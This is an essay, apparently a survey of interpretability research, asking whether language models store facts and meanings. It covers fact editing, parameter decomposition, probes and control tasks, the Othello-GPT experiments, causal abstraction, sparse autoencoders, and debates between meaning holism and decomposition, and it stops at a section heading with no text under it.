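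Editing one layer of a network seems able to change a fact stored in another, much as an amendment on the last page of a contract can overrule a clause on page 3. A successful edit therefore may not show where the fact was stored. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any fact, so Hase and colleagues' result counts less against that general picture than against using tracing to decide where to edit.

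Tracing identifies activations that carry enough information to restore an answer, and editing identifies weights that can override it, but neither procedure shows where the network stored the answer. This counts heavily against the idea that a meaning is stored at one location in the weights. The weights must still account for the answer, since an untrained network with the same design would not give it. The answer may depend on many layers at once, or on several routes that duplicate one another.

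### One cause behind many abilities

Philosophers faced a similar problem with human grammar. Speakers follow rules they can't state, and W. V. Quine asked how anyone could tell which rules guide them when several sets of rules fit everything they say. Gareth Evans and Martin Davies looked for the answer in the causes of the behaviour. Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. One speaker has learned each sentence separately, while another has one internal state for each name and each predicate. The two use the language in the same way, but damage to the second speaker's state for a name would affect all ten sentences containing that name, whereas the first speaker could lose one of those sentences and keep the other nine.

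The second speaker has what Davies calls tacit knowledge. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains Davies's account with a network that answers "Paris" to any question about where the Eiffel Tower is. The network tacitly knows the fact if a single causal factor produces all of these answers, but only conforms to the rule if it has memorised each question separately. Davies also requires that the inputs and outputs have meanings, and that inputs with the same meaning share some physical property that activates the common factor.

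A factor that a language model uses to process many inputs has to persist from one input to the next, so it must belong to the weights. It doesn't have to be confined to one layer, so it makes more sense to look for tacit knowledge than for a specific location in the network.

Davies denied that networks with distributed representations, in which many units together represent each thing, could have tacit knowledge. He argued that the activations for "coffee" differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two phrases share no property that could trigger the same process. Budding replies that the activations need only be close together, as they are in a transformer's embeddings, for the network to process them in similar ways. As evidence she cites ROME, where editing one sentence about a fact also changes the answers to paraphrases but leaves most unrelated answers alone. She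 calls this evidence preliminary, noting the imperfect scores and the findings of Hase and colleagues.

Her reply to Davies seems right in principle, since a lock can accept keys that differ slightly, but the evidence is weaker. The paraphrases in the standard test for these edits always keep the exact wording of the subject, so they show a common factor that responds to the name "Eiffel Tower", but not that it would respond to "the iron tower Parisians built for the 1889 exhibition". ROME also installs a new association. Five routes to "Paris" could all pass through the activations at the end of the name, and an edit there would change all five answers even if the network had memorised each one separately. Evans's test of damage would give better evidence. We would need to remove something from the weights, without choosing it for its effect on all the paraphrases, and see whether the related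 answers failed together.

### Taking the weights apart

Recent work looks for common factors directly in the weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) reviews earlier attempts, which mostly read individual weights or applied standard matrix factorisations, and proposes attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes the method as scoring how much each component contributes to an output and training the components so that a few high-scoring ones are enough for any one example.

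Each component needs as much memory as the entire network, and the results depend heavily on the settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, judged the method impractical for these reasons and replaced the full-size components with smaller pieces:

W ≈ Σᵢ uᵢvᵢᵀ

Each piece responds to one input direction, vᵢ, and writes to one output direction, uᵢ. A second model learns to estimate which pieces matter for each input. In small artificial networks with known mechanisms, the new method recovered those mechanisms better than the old one.

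Many different sets of pieces add up to the original weights, just as 12 is both 7 + 5 and 100 − 88. A decomposition could therefore contain invented pieces that cancel each other out. Removing both would do no harm, but removing only one would ruin the output. To exclude such pairs, the method requires that the supposedly unnecessary pieces can be removed, wholly or partly, in any combination without harming the output. The stochastic version tests random combinations, so it can miss the damaging ones.

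Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, search for the combinations that do the most damage. They applied this adversarial version to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. One of the pieces they found responds to certain linking verbs, such as forms of "to be", and works with another to detect "it" followed by such a verb. Many pieces in the attention layers extend over several attention heads, the parallel units that engineers divide attention into, so the network's working parts don't match the parts its designers built. Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model's weights by hand, which changed how it predicts emotions.

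This is better evidence about weights than ROME provides, because the pieces have to account for what the network already does. But it comes from a model about ninety times smaller than GPT-J, and the method assumes that the network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a network without this kind of modularity couldn't be split into separate working parts.

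Another approach is to train a network so that its weights are easier to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. A circuit is a set of units and connections that produces some behaviour. For simple tasks, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" models that predict text about equally well. Removing a circuit's units badly damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

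*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines individual weights in sparse models trained on computer code and on simple stories. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, which was not true of the dense models, including Pythia-70m. Even a weight with a clear role on one kind of text may do something different in another circuit.

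But the readable weights of a sparse network don't show that an ordinary, dense network has the same parts in a less readable form. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* tries to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps that convert each model's activations into the other's.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited a network's activity instead of its weights. Their five-layer model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 feed-forward units in each layer but lets only eight of them be active at a time. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", it gives "eat" a probability of 0.98, and 11 units are enough to preserve 95 per cent of that figure. However, the model needs many more units overall, since a dense model with an eighth as many predicted text about as well.

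Korznikov and colleagues then trained a dense feed-forward layer to imitate a sparse one. Each unit in the dense copy combined about 150 units of the original. The copy's individual units would have been hard to interpret, even though the layer it learned to imitate had fairly clear parts.

### Can the parts stand for anything?

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, distinguishes "fine-grained" models from "highly idealized" ones. A linear regression that predicts a person's weight from height and age is fine-grained because each coefficient stands for something, such as the expected change in weight for each extra centimetre of height. Physicists' models of fluids as particles hopping between points on a grid are highly idealized. The overall flow resembles that of a liquid, but the points and hops don't correspond to anything in the liquid. Duede argues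 that we have no good reason to class neural networks as fine-grained, and extends the argument to transformers.

Duede's main reason is that networks spread information across their units. If every unit takes part in representing everything, no unit has content of its own, and changing one weight alters the representation everywhere. He compares this with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a signal as a sum of waves, so a change at one moment in the signal affects all the waves. He adds that retraining the network or slightly changing its training data would give every unit a different role.

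I think the comparison with Fourier transforms helps his opponents. The transform is reversible, so although it spreads information about one moment in a recording across all the waves, we can recover that information by changing back to the original description. Parameter decomposition is a search for a description of this kind. The dense copy in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment also shows that units can look hopelessly mixed even when the function they learned has a simpler description, although the researchers knew that description beforehand. It also doesn't matter much that another training run would have distributed the roles differently, just as "cat" has a meaning in English even though English speakers could have used another word.

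Duede has a better point when he distinguishes between explaining how a network reaches its output and showing that its parts correspond to things in the world. The part that detects "it" followed by a linking verb helps explain the network's predictions. It also corresponds to something outside the network, a construction in English, so a language model can be fine-grained about the language it was trained on. To be fine-grained about the Space Needle too, the model would need a part that corresponds to the tower and not only to how people write about it.

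## How can a test tell structure the network uses from structure the investigator reads in?

Activations carry traces of most of what is in the input, so an investigator who looks for the Space Needle in a network will probably find some trace of it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, illustrate the problem with a pond. If someone throws in block letters that spell a word, an observer with good enough equipment might work out the word from the ripples, even though nothing in the pond uses that information.

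Researchers have to show that the network uses the structure they found, and that the structure didn't come from their own labels and measurements.

### Probes and control tasks

A linear probe learns one vector for each label, say "noun" and "verb". It takes the dot product of each with the network's activation vector and picks the label with the higher result. Researchers fit the probe to labelled examples and test it on new ones. High accuracy on the new examples shows that a linear probe can recover the labels from the activations, but not that the network ever does so.

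The probe's accuracy may also come mostly from what the probe itself learned, rather than from structure in the network. A non-linear probe has a hidden layer, so it is a small neural network and could learn the labels from almost any activations that identify the word.

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this, the control task. Suppose researchers toss a coin for every word in the vocabulary, so that "cat" might be an A and "sofa" a B, and each word keeps its label wherever it occurs. They toss the coins after the network's training, so nothing in the network can correspond to the results. A probe can learn them only by memorising which word got which label. Here are some invented scores, in per cent:

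| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, non-linear | 97 | 95 | 2 |
| Linear | 93 | 61 | 32 |

Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. The large probe scores higher on nouns and verbs, but it does nearly as well on random labels, so it may have memorised the real labels too. The linear probe's 93 per cent is better evidence that the activations separate nouns from verbs.

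Selectivity guards against memorising but little else. Because nouns often follow "the", a probe for nouns may actually detect the preceding word, and it would still score higher on the real labels than on random ones.

### Comparing patterns of similarity

Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, needs no labels. Researchers measure how much each pair of items differs in one system, such as a network's activations, and in another, such as people's ratings. Then they correlate the two sets of differences. Cowley and colleagues made this kind of comparison between kinds of water and temperatures. A high correlation shows that the two systems arrange the items similarly, even if they have no direction in common.

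A network can correlate highly with human judgments while capturing very little of the structure in them. Suppose people rate the difference between a cat and a dog at 0.2, between a spoon and a fork at 0.1, and between any animal and any piece of cutlery at 0.9. A network that records only whether a thing is alive would have differences of 0 within each group and 1 between the groups. Over the six pairs, the correlation between the human and network differences is 0.997, although the network doesn't distinguish a cat from a dog. With more items, researchers could detect this by calculating the correlation within each group.

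Zero is also often the wrong baseline, as Cowley and colleagues' random pairings showed. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes another case, involving the claim that models converge on the same overall arrangement as they become more capable. When Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected the similarity scores for the scale of the models, they found much weaker evidence for this claim, though the same items still tended to be close neighbours across models.

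### Changing the activations

To show that a network uses the structure they find in it, researchers have to intervene in its computation, because probes and similarity scores can't show this. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. Meng and colleagues used a version of this, called causal tracing, to look for facts.

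If changing a network's activations changes its output, the activations affect it, but we still don't know what they do. Cutting a radio's power cable stops the music, but the cable doesn't represent music. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call this the gap between causal relevance and causal role, and give an example from birdsong. When researchers suddenly silence a certain brain region in a zebra finch, its singing breaks down at once, but when they destroy the region permanently, the singing recovers. The sudden silencing disturbed other circuits that can work without the region once they adjust.

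Hu and colleagues cite work in which later parts of a language model also partly made up for removed attention heads, by an amount that varied with the input. So a small effect from removing a part doesn't prove that the network wasn't using it, and a large effect may come from the disturbance itself. Patching results can also depend on how researchers corrupt the input and score the output. An intervention is much more informative when researchers use a hypothesis to predict exactly which outputs should change, and to what.

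### A network that learned Othello

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and all the trapped discs change colour. A single move can therefore alter squares that have stayed the same for many turns.

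Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of squares, such as A4 or H6, and the network never received the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before. The error rate rose only to 0.02 per cent when the researchers left out every training game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, so the network had not simply memorised games.

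*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) frames the question as whether the network relies on superficial statistics or keeps an internal representation of the board. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A probe that labelled every square "empty" would be wrong for 47 per cent of them. A linear probe on an untrained copy of the network was wrong for only about 27 per cent, because random weights scramble the record of moves without erasing it. On the trained network, the best linear probe was still wrong for 20.4 per cent.

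The comparison with the untrained copy shows that most of the probe's improvement over guessing did not depend on training. Without that comparison, getting four squares in five right would have looked like evidence of learned structure.

With non-linear probes, the error fell to 1.7 per cent on the trained network but stayed at about 26 per cent on the untrained one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that such a probe might itself compute the board from the moves. The result on the untrained network partly answers this, since a probe that could compute the board from any record of the moves should have done so there too. But the trained network might still only store the moves in a form that is easier for the probe to use, without computing the board.

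Li and colleagues then edited the board. To turn a white disc on E6 black, they adjusted the activations x in small steps until the probe reported the new position:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

L is the probe's error measured against the altered board, and α is the step size. They repeated this in several successive layers, because otherwise information about the old board would have reached later layers.

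If the altered board allowed N legal moves, the researchers took the network's top N predictions and counted each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. On 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

This is strong evidence because the prediction was so specific. If the network had relied on correlations between moves, changing a probe's reading of E6 should not have produced the legal moves for a position that can't occur. Tests on ordinary language can rarely be this exact, since no rulebook lists the ways a sentence may continue.

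### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially non-linear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) corrected this in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. When they trained a linear probe to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, its accuracy reached 99.6 per cent, up from at most 75.0 per cent.

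A little algebra explains the difference. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. The disc is black when m × t = 1 and white when m × t = −1. A linear probe can't multiply m by t, only calculate am + bt + c and answer "black" if the result is positive. The two cases in which the disc is black require

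a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0

and adding these gives c > 0. The two cases in which it is white require

a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0

which gives c < 0. No linear probe can satisfy both, however plainly the network encodes m and t. The non-linear probe succeeded because its hidden layer could do the multiplication. The network did track the board, but the researchers had asked about it in terms that the network didn't use.

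When the board is described in the right terms, adding a vector is enough to edit the network's representation of it. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations at each layer. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when the edit changed a disc's colour, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when it erased a disc. They also found part of the mechanism in the weights. They calculated the vector that the first layer's attention heads write when someone plays on a square, and found it roughly opposite to the probe's vector for "empty", with an average cosine of −0.86.

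The network's representation of the board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete correct board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that simpler shortcuts are enough once most squares are full. Editing the represented board still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network seems to use both the board and the shortcuts.

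One of their baselines was weak, because a probe on an untrained network scored about 35 per cent, when always answering "empty" would have scored about 53. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) sets a more demanding baseline by calculating how well one could predict each square from the moves if no disc ever changed colour. It counts only what a probe scores above that baseline. Measured this way, the evidence for an internal board is strongest when the probe's labels are "mine" and "yours".

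Other researchers have varied the network and the game. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that a linear representation of the board appears even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head, and becomes clearer in deeper ones. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report linking the models' features to the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy without labelled examples, and finding very similar features across models. *MetaOthello* (2026) defines a family of games by a starting board, a rule for which moves are legal and a rule for what each move changes. The same list of moves can occur in two of these games and lead to different boards, so researchers can distinguish a record of the moves from a representation of the position.

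### Can the activations be mistaken?

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three conditions under which a pattern of activations represents a property of the input:

- The activations carry information about the property.
- The system uses that information to perform its task.
- The activations can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

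The pond meets only the first condition. Judging by the probes and edits, the network, which researchers call Othello-GPT, meets the first two.

Harding motivates the last condition with an imagined failure. BERT, an early language model from Google, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. This explains the failure only if some activations normally mark a word's part of speech, those activations wrongly marked "waltzes" as a verb, and later layers processed it as a verb because of that. Harding presents the conditions as building blocks that different theories of representation can adapt, not as a complete definition.

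*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions close to the first two but drops misrepresentation, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. The remaining conditions may be enough for explaining behaviour. Misrepresentation is harder to drop when the question is about meaning, because if a word applied correctly to whatever prompted someone to say it, it would have no meaning that a speaker could get wrong.

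The edits to Othello-GPT partly meet the condition, since they gave the network a false board and it predicted moves that fit that board. A mistake the network made without intervention would be more convincing. Li and colleagues also trained a version on championship games, and 5.17 per cent of its top predictions were illegal. If a probe showed that the network had computed the wrong board and that these moves were legal on it, the errors would count as misrepresentation.

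### When the mapping does the work

Two explanations can predict the same outputs but differ on how the network produces them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) therefore distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match the network's. Causal abstraction is one way to test whether the steps match.

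The sentence "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm for such sentences first works out whether the giver was introduced first or second, then names the other person. To test whether a network follows this algorithm, researchers take another sentence in which the giver comes first, such as "Tom and Anna found a book. Tom gave it to". Copying the result of the first step from this sentence into the algorithm's run on the mango sentence changes the algorithm's answer to "Kristi". The researchers then make the corresponding change in the network.

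To find what in the network corresponds to the algorithm's first step, the researchers use an alignment map φ, which rewrites the activations h as a new list of numbers and assigns some of them to that step. They calculate φ(h) for both sentences, copy the assigned numbers from one list into the other, convert the result back into activations with φ⁻¹, and let the network finish. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials in which the network and the algorithm then agree.

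Researchers learn φ from examples, and how much a match shows depends on how flexible they allow φ to be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any reversible function, a perfect match exists between any network and any algorithm that meet a few conditions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, that every layer has activations that lead to each possible answer, and that the network solves the task. An unrestricted φ can then, in effect, identify each input from its activations and convert every swap into activations that give the answer the algorithm requires.

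The experiments go further than the theorem because they include networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues applied a non-linear map with several layers to Pythia, a family of small language models. On sentences like the one about the mango, they reached 100 per cent agreement for models with random weights, so a network that has learned nothing can get a perfect score on this test.

One answer is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model tested, with 410 million weights, a linear map came close to perfect agreement only after full training, and the map's score rose roughly in step with the model's ability. But the restriction assumes that networks encode information linearly, which is part of what researchers want to find out. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they may have learned some of the task themselves.

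Researchers can also report how accuracy grows with the complexity of the map, but nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies.

The more promising reply is to test the map on new material. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map failed. A map that works only for the names it was trained on has likely memorised them. This test resembles the control task, but it doesn't require the investigator to decide in advance what form the network stores information in.

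The Othello experiments show why such a decision is risky. Anyone who accepted only linear probes and tested whether each piece was black or white would have missed the network's representation of the board. The non-linear probe found that representation, but wrongly suggested that the network encodes it non-linearly.

### What the labels leave out

Many researchers now start with sparse autoencoders, which identify features without a predefined list of concepts. Researchers must still interpret each feature. When there are millions, they usually have a second language model read passages that activate a feature and write a description of it. The description scores well if the model can use it to predict where else the feature will be active. This procedure doesn't test how the feature affects the network's output.

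In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested features of this kind in Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta. They tried to reproduce the AI company Anthropic's claims that the features are interpretable and that people can steer a model with them. In one of Anthropic's examples, researchers raised a transit infrastructure feature to five times its maximum value, and the model's advice on getting to a nearby shop changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge".

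Ronge and colleagues reproduced the basic effects but found them fragile. Steering depended on the layer, the strength of the change and the context, and features with similar themes were hard to tell apart. The paper's title mentions both coffee and coffins, which suggests that a feature labelled "coffee" may partly track the four letters the words share, as one of Geva and colleagues' keys tracked spelling with "press".

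They recommend that safety research focus more on predicting and controlling what models write than on interpreting their internals. That is sensible advice for an engineer, but it doesn't help determine whether a network models meaning, because we could reliably control its output without knowing the answer.

Fragile results can still be useful if researchers find out what stays constant. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of what to study, whether a unit, a feature or a whole circuit, as a hypothesis to revise. They cite a finding that individual features vary when researchers retrain a sparse autoencoder, while the larger subspaces containing them stay the same. If so, a claim about the subspace is safer than a claim about the coffee feature. They also recommend working out how the parts depend on one another. In their example, two regions, one on each side of a mouse's brain,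 prepare its next movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, normal activity quickly returned. When they silenced both, it had not returned by the time the mouse had to move. Each side could evidently restore the other, which silencing only one side would not have shown.

Pierucci and colleagues point out that most methods begin with a concept people already have, but a model may use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. They argue that an idealised network with infinitely many internal states has more properties than there are finite descriptions, because there are only as many finite descriptions as whole numbers. The argument is valid but proves little about real networks. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so a real network of fixed size has finitely many states, and each property of those states has a finite description, though perhaps one too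 long for anyone to read. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether trained models use such properties.

A good probe score for a human concept doesn't mean that the model divides things up as people do. Russian, for example, has separate basic words for light blue and dark blue. If a model kept the two apart, a probe trained on the English label "blue" could score perfectly without revealing the difference. Researchers can locate a distinction, measure when it is active and test what it does before they have a name for it.

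### A checklist

A test that claims to find semantic structure in a network should pass these checks:

1. The researchers say in advance what structure they expect and what result would count against it.
2. The score beats random labels, an untrained network of the same design, and the best guess from simple facts about the text.
3. The mapping from activations to meanings also works for words and sentences that played no part in fitting it.
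4. Editing the structure changes the output in the particular way the hypothesis predicts and leaves unrelated outputs alone.
5. When the activations get something wrong, the network's output goes wrong in the matching way.
6. The result holds up when the researchers change the layer, the strength of the edit or the training run.
7. Where the wording of a text and the things it describes would give different structures, the network's structure follows the things.

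## Is meaning in a network a web of relations or a sum of parts?

Researchers testing a network for meaning must first decide what structure to look for, and theories of word meaning disagree about that. If the meaning of "king" consists of its relations to other words, they should study the pattern of distances among the vectors. If the meaning is made of parts, such as "male" and "monarch", they should look for one component that the vector for "king" shares with "uncle" and another that it shares with "queen". If each word has its meaning independently of the others, they can't learn what "king" means from either the distances or the components.

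### Sheep, bachelors and atoms

Meaning holism, the view that a word's meaning depends on its relations to many or all other words, comes partly from linguistics. In *Course in General Linguistics* (1916), Ferdinand de Saussure rejected the idea that a language is a list of names for things, partly because that would require people to have ready-made concepts before they have words. For him, a sign joins a concept to a sound-image, the mental impression of a sound, and the pairing is arbitrary. For example, the concept of an ox goes with *bœuf* in French and *Ochs* in German.

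Saussure thought a word gets its "value" from its contrast with other words. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, recall his example of the French *mouton*, which covers both the animal and its meat. The English "sheep" has a narrower value because English also has "mutton". If "mutton" fell out of use and people called the meat "sheep", the value of "sheep" would change, although the animals would stay the same.

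W. V. Quine came to holism from the philosophy of science, arguing that scientific statements yield predictions only in combination with the rest of a theory, and that theoretical sentences get their meaning from the theory as a whole. Grindrod and colleagues use a version of holism about words, on which the relations among a language's expressions partly determine what those expressions mean. Some philosophers take the relevant relations to be inferential, whereas word vectors record similarities in how words are used.

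In 1963 Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor took a different approach, called decomposition, which treats word meanings as made up of more basic meanings. The meaning of "bachelor", for example, contains "man", while the meaning of "breakfast" does not. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, points out that decomposition is compatible with holism, since if every word contained every basic meaning to some degree, the basic meanings would relate each word to all the others.

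Fodor later gave up decomposition and argued for atomism, the view that a word could keep its meaning however the rest of the language changed. He thought that few words beyond "bachelor" and "vixen" had been successfully defined, and he saw little evidence that children learn basic meanings first and combine them afterwards. For an atomist, "dog" means what it does because of its connection with dogs, so its meaning doesn't depend on its relations to "cat" and "bark".

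### Turning the space round

Word vectors seem to favour holism because the numbers in a single vector tell us nothing by themselves. Suppose a matrix R rotates the whole space. Every vector gets new coordinates, but for any two vectors a and b,

(Ra) · (Rb) = a · b

so all the angles and straight-line distances stay the same. (Grindrod and colleagues add city-block distance, the sum of the differences along each axis, but rotation can change that. The point (1, 0) is 1 block from the origin, and after a turn of 45 degrees it is at about (0.71, 0.71), which is 1.41 blocks away.) Word2vec makes its predictions from products of word and context vectors, so it would predict exactly the same text after we rotated both sets together.

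*Computation and its Connotations*, a review of Leif Weatherby's book *Language Machines*, describes word2vec as the clearest vindication of Saussure's structuralism anyone had produced. The review adds that networks with different random starting weights tend to converge on the same relative values, but gives no evidence for this. Grindrod and colleagues are more careful, citing a 2018 study by Antoniak and Mimno as a warning that such vectors may not be consistent.

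Word2vec's predictions don't determine the distances between words. If we double the first number in every word vector and halve the first number in every context vector, the products of word and context vectors stay the same, and so do the predictions, yet some words move further apart than others. The text determines how words relate to contexts, but the distances between words also depend on how training divides those products between the two sets of vectors.

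Rotation preserves sums as well as distances. If the vector for "king" is the sum of a vector for "male" and one for "monarch", it will still be their sum after the rotation. The argument therefore refutes only the idea that particular coordinates carry meanings. Someone who believes in decomposition can still say that basic meanings are directions, which rotate along with the word vectors.

### Every text that contains "red"

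*An enriched category theory of language* (Bradley, Terilla and Vlassopoulos, 2021) gives holism a more abstract form. Category theory, a branch of mathematics, studies objects through the arrows between them. Here the objects are expressions, and an arrow runs from x to y whenever y contains x, for example from "red" to "red firetruck" and to "bright red ruby". By the Yoneda lemma, any two objects with the same relations to all the others are interchangeable, and in that sense an object's relations determine it completely.

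Suppose that, in this category, exactly the same texts contain x and y. Since x contains itself, it must also contain y. By the same reasoning, y contains x, so they are the same expression.

The proof works just as well for "qzx" as for "red". It also separates "sofa" from "couch", since the one-word text "sofa" doesn't contain "couch". So the relations described so far identify strings of letters, not meanings. Bradley and colleagues then label each arrow with the probability that x continues as y, because it matters to the meaning of "red" that people write "red firetruck" more often than "red idea". They take the meaning of a text to be the function that gives the probability of every possible extension. To count "sofa" and "couch" as near-synonyms, we would still have to compare what surrounds each word and leave out the word itself. Training does roughly this when it gives similar vectors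 to passages that people continue in the same ways.

### Does anyone ever mean the same?

If every word's meaning depends on all the others, changing the meaning of one word changes the meanings of all the rest. No two people have quite the same vocabulary, so no two people would mean the same thing by any word, and it would be a mystery how they understand each other. Fodor and Ernest Lepore pressed this instability objection in 1992.

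Holists usually reply that communication needs only similar meanings. Fodor and Lepore answered that any two things are similar in some respect, so holists have to say which respect counts. Two words can be close together in one vector space and far apart in another with different dimensions, so distance doesn't settle which respect counts, though it seems to be an exact measure. Distances within one space also don't give us a way to compare that space with another. If Anna's words occupy a space of 300 dimensions and Ben's a space of 500, no distance is defined between her "know" and his.

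Grindrod and colleagues reply that a word's meaning lies in its relations to its neighbours, not in its location. On this "differential" view, what matters is that "know" can have the same neighbours in spaces of 300 and 500 dimensions. Researchers already rely on these relations when they study how words change meaning. In 2016 Hamilton and colleagues lined up vectors from different historical periods, then checked whether the neighbours of "awful" reflected its known shift from awe-inspiring to bad.

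To test how stable a word's nearest neighbours are, Grindrod and colleagues counted which words occur within ten words of each other in Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words. They then added an Ernest Hemingway story of just under 1,500 words and counted again. The nine nearest neighbours of "know", which Stein uses 1,405 times and Hemingway 3 times, stayed in the same order, though their similarity scores all changed slightly (the score for "understand" went from 0.95231 to 0.95284). "Glass", which Stein uses twice and Hemingway five times, lost all nine of its neighbours. Words like "chandeliers" and "prisms" were replaced by words like "saucer" and "waiter", because Hemingway's story takes place in a café.

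Grindrod and colleagues also trained word2vec on 143 million words of Wikipedia, with and without the 21 million words of the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. The ten nearest neighbours of "can" stayed the same, except that the last two changed places. "Atomism" occurs 9 times in the Wikipedia articles and 662 times in the encyclopedia, yet seven of its ten nearest neighbours stayed the same. Word2vec starts from random numbers, so some of the change for "atomism" may not be due to the added text, as they acknowledge.

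These results count against the claim that any change to a language disrupts all of it. Common words keep their positions, and rare words move when people start to use them differently, which is what we would want. Grindrod and colleagues don't say how similar two meanings must be for communication to succeed, but they suggest that success comes in degrees. For example, a guest who says he likes peas may discover only at dinner that his host took "peas" to mean marrowfat peas.

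A word's nearest neighbours don't always show what it means. In the Wikipedia vectors, the closest words to "atomism" are "hermeneutics", "marxian" and "literalism", which suggest that it is a scholarly term but not what atomists believe. The second-closest word to "can" is "must", although being able to leave is very different from having to.

The reply to Fodor and Lepore also matches neighbours by their spelling. If Anna and Ben both have "understand" and "see" next to "know", they arrange the same written words in the same way. Whether they mean the same by "know" then depends on whether they mean the same by "understand" and "see", and a holist can answer that only by pointing to further neighbours. The shared arrangement settles this only if arrangement fixes meaning, which is the claim in dispute.

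### A dictionary of directions

Evidence for decomposition comes from a different kind of measurement. A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, because the network encodes more features than it has units. It can give each feature its own direction because a space with many dimensions has room for a vast number of nearly perpendicular directions. Researchers call this superposition, and its drawback is that activating one feature slightly activates others.

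A sparse autoencoder tries to pull the features apart. It takes a vector x from the network and turns it into a longer list f, with one number for each entry in its dictionary:

f = σ(Ex + b)

The matrix E and the vector b are weights that the autoencoder learns. In the simplest version, σ replaces negative numbers with zero. Each dictionary entry also has a direction d in the network's activation space, and the autoencoder rebuilds x by adding up these directions in the amounts that f specifies:

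x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + c

where c is a fixed vector, also learned. Training then adjusts all these weights to reduce the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared difference between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is a penalty on activity, weighted by λ. The penalty favors using only a few dictionary entries at a time, which makes the copy less accurate, but without it an autoencoder with a large dictionary could simply copy x. Engineers keep every direction at length 1 because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the directions longer and the amounts smaller.

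In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries. Even the largest used only about 44 entries at a time on average.

Many of the entries challenge holism because they respond to something a person can recognise. The vector for "king" might get its meaning from features such as *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*, and lie near "queen" only because the two share some of these features. Context could then add and remove features. In Grindrod's example, "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the vector for "lion" might lose *ferocious* and gain *cuddly*.

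### The cut-up page and the grim mouth

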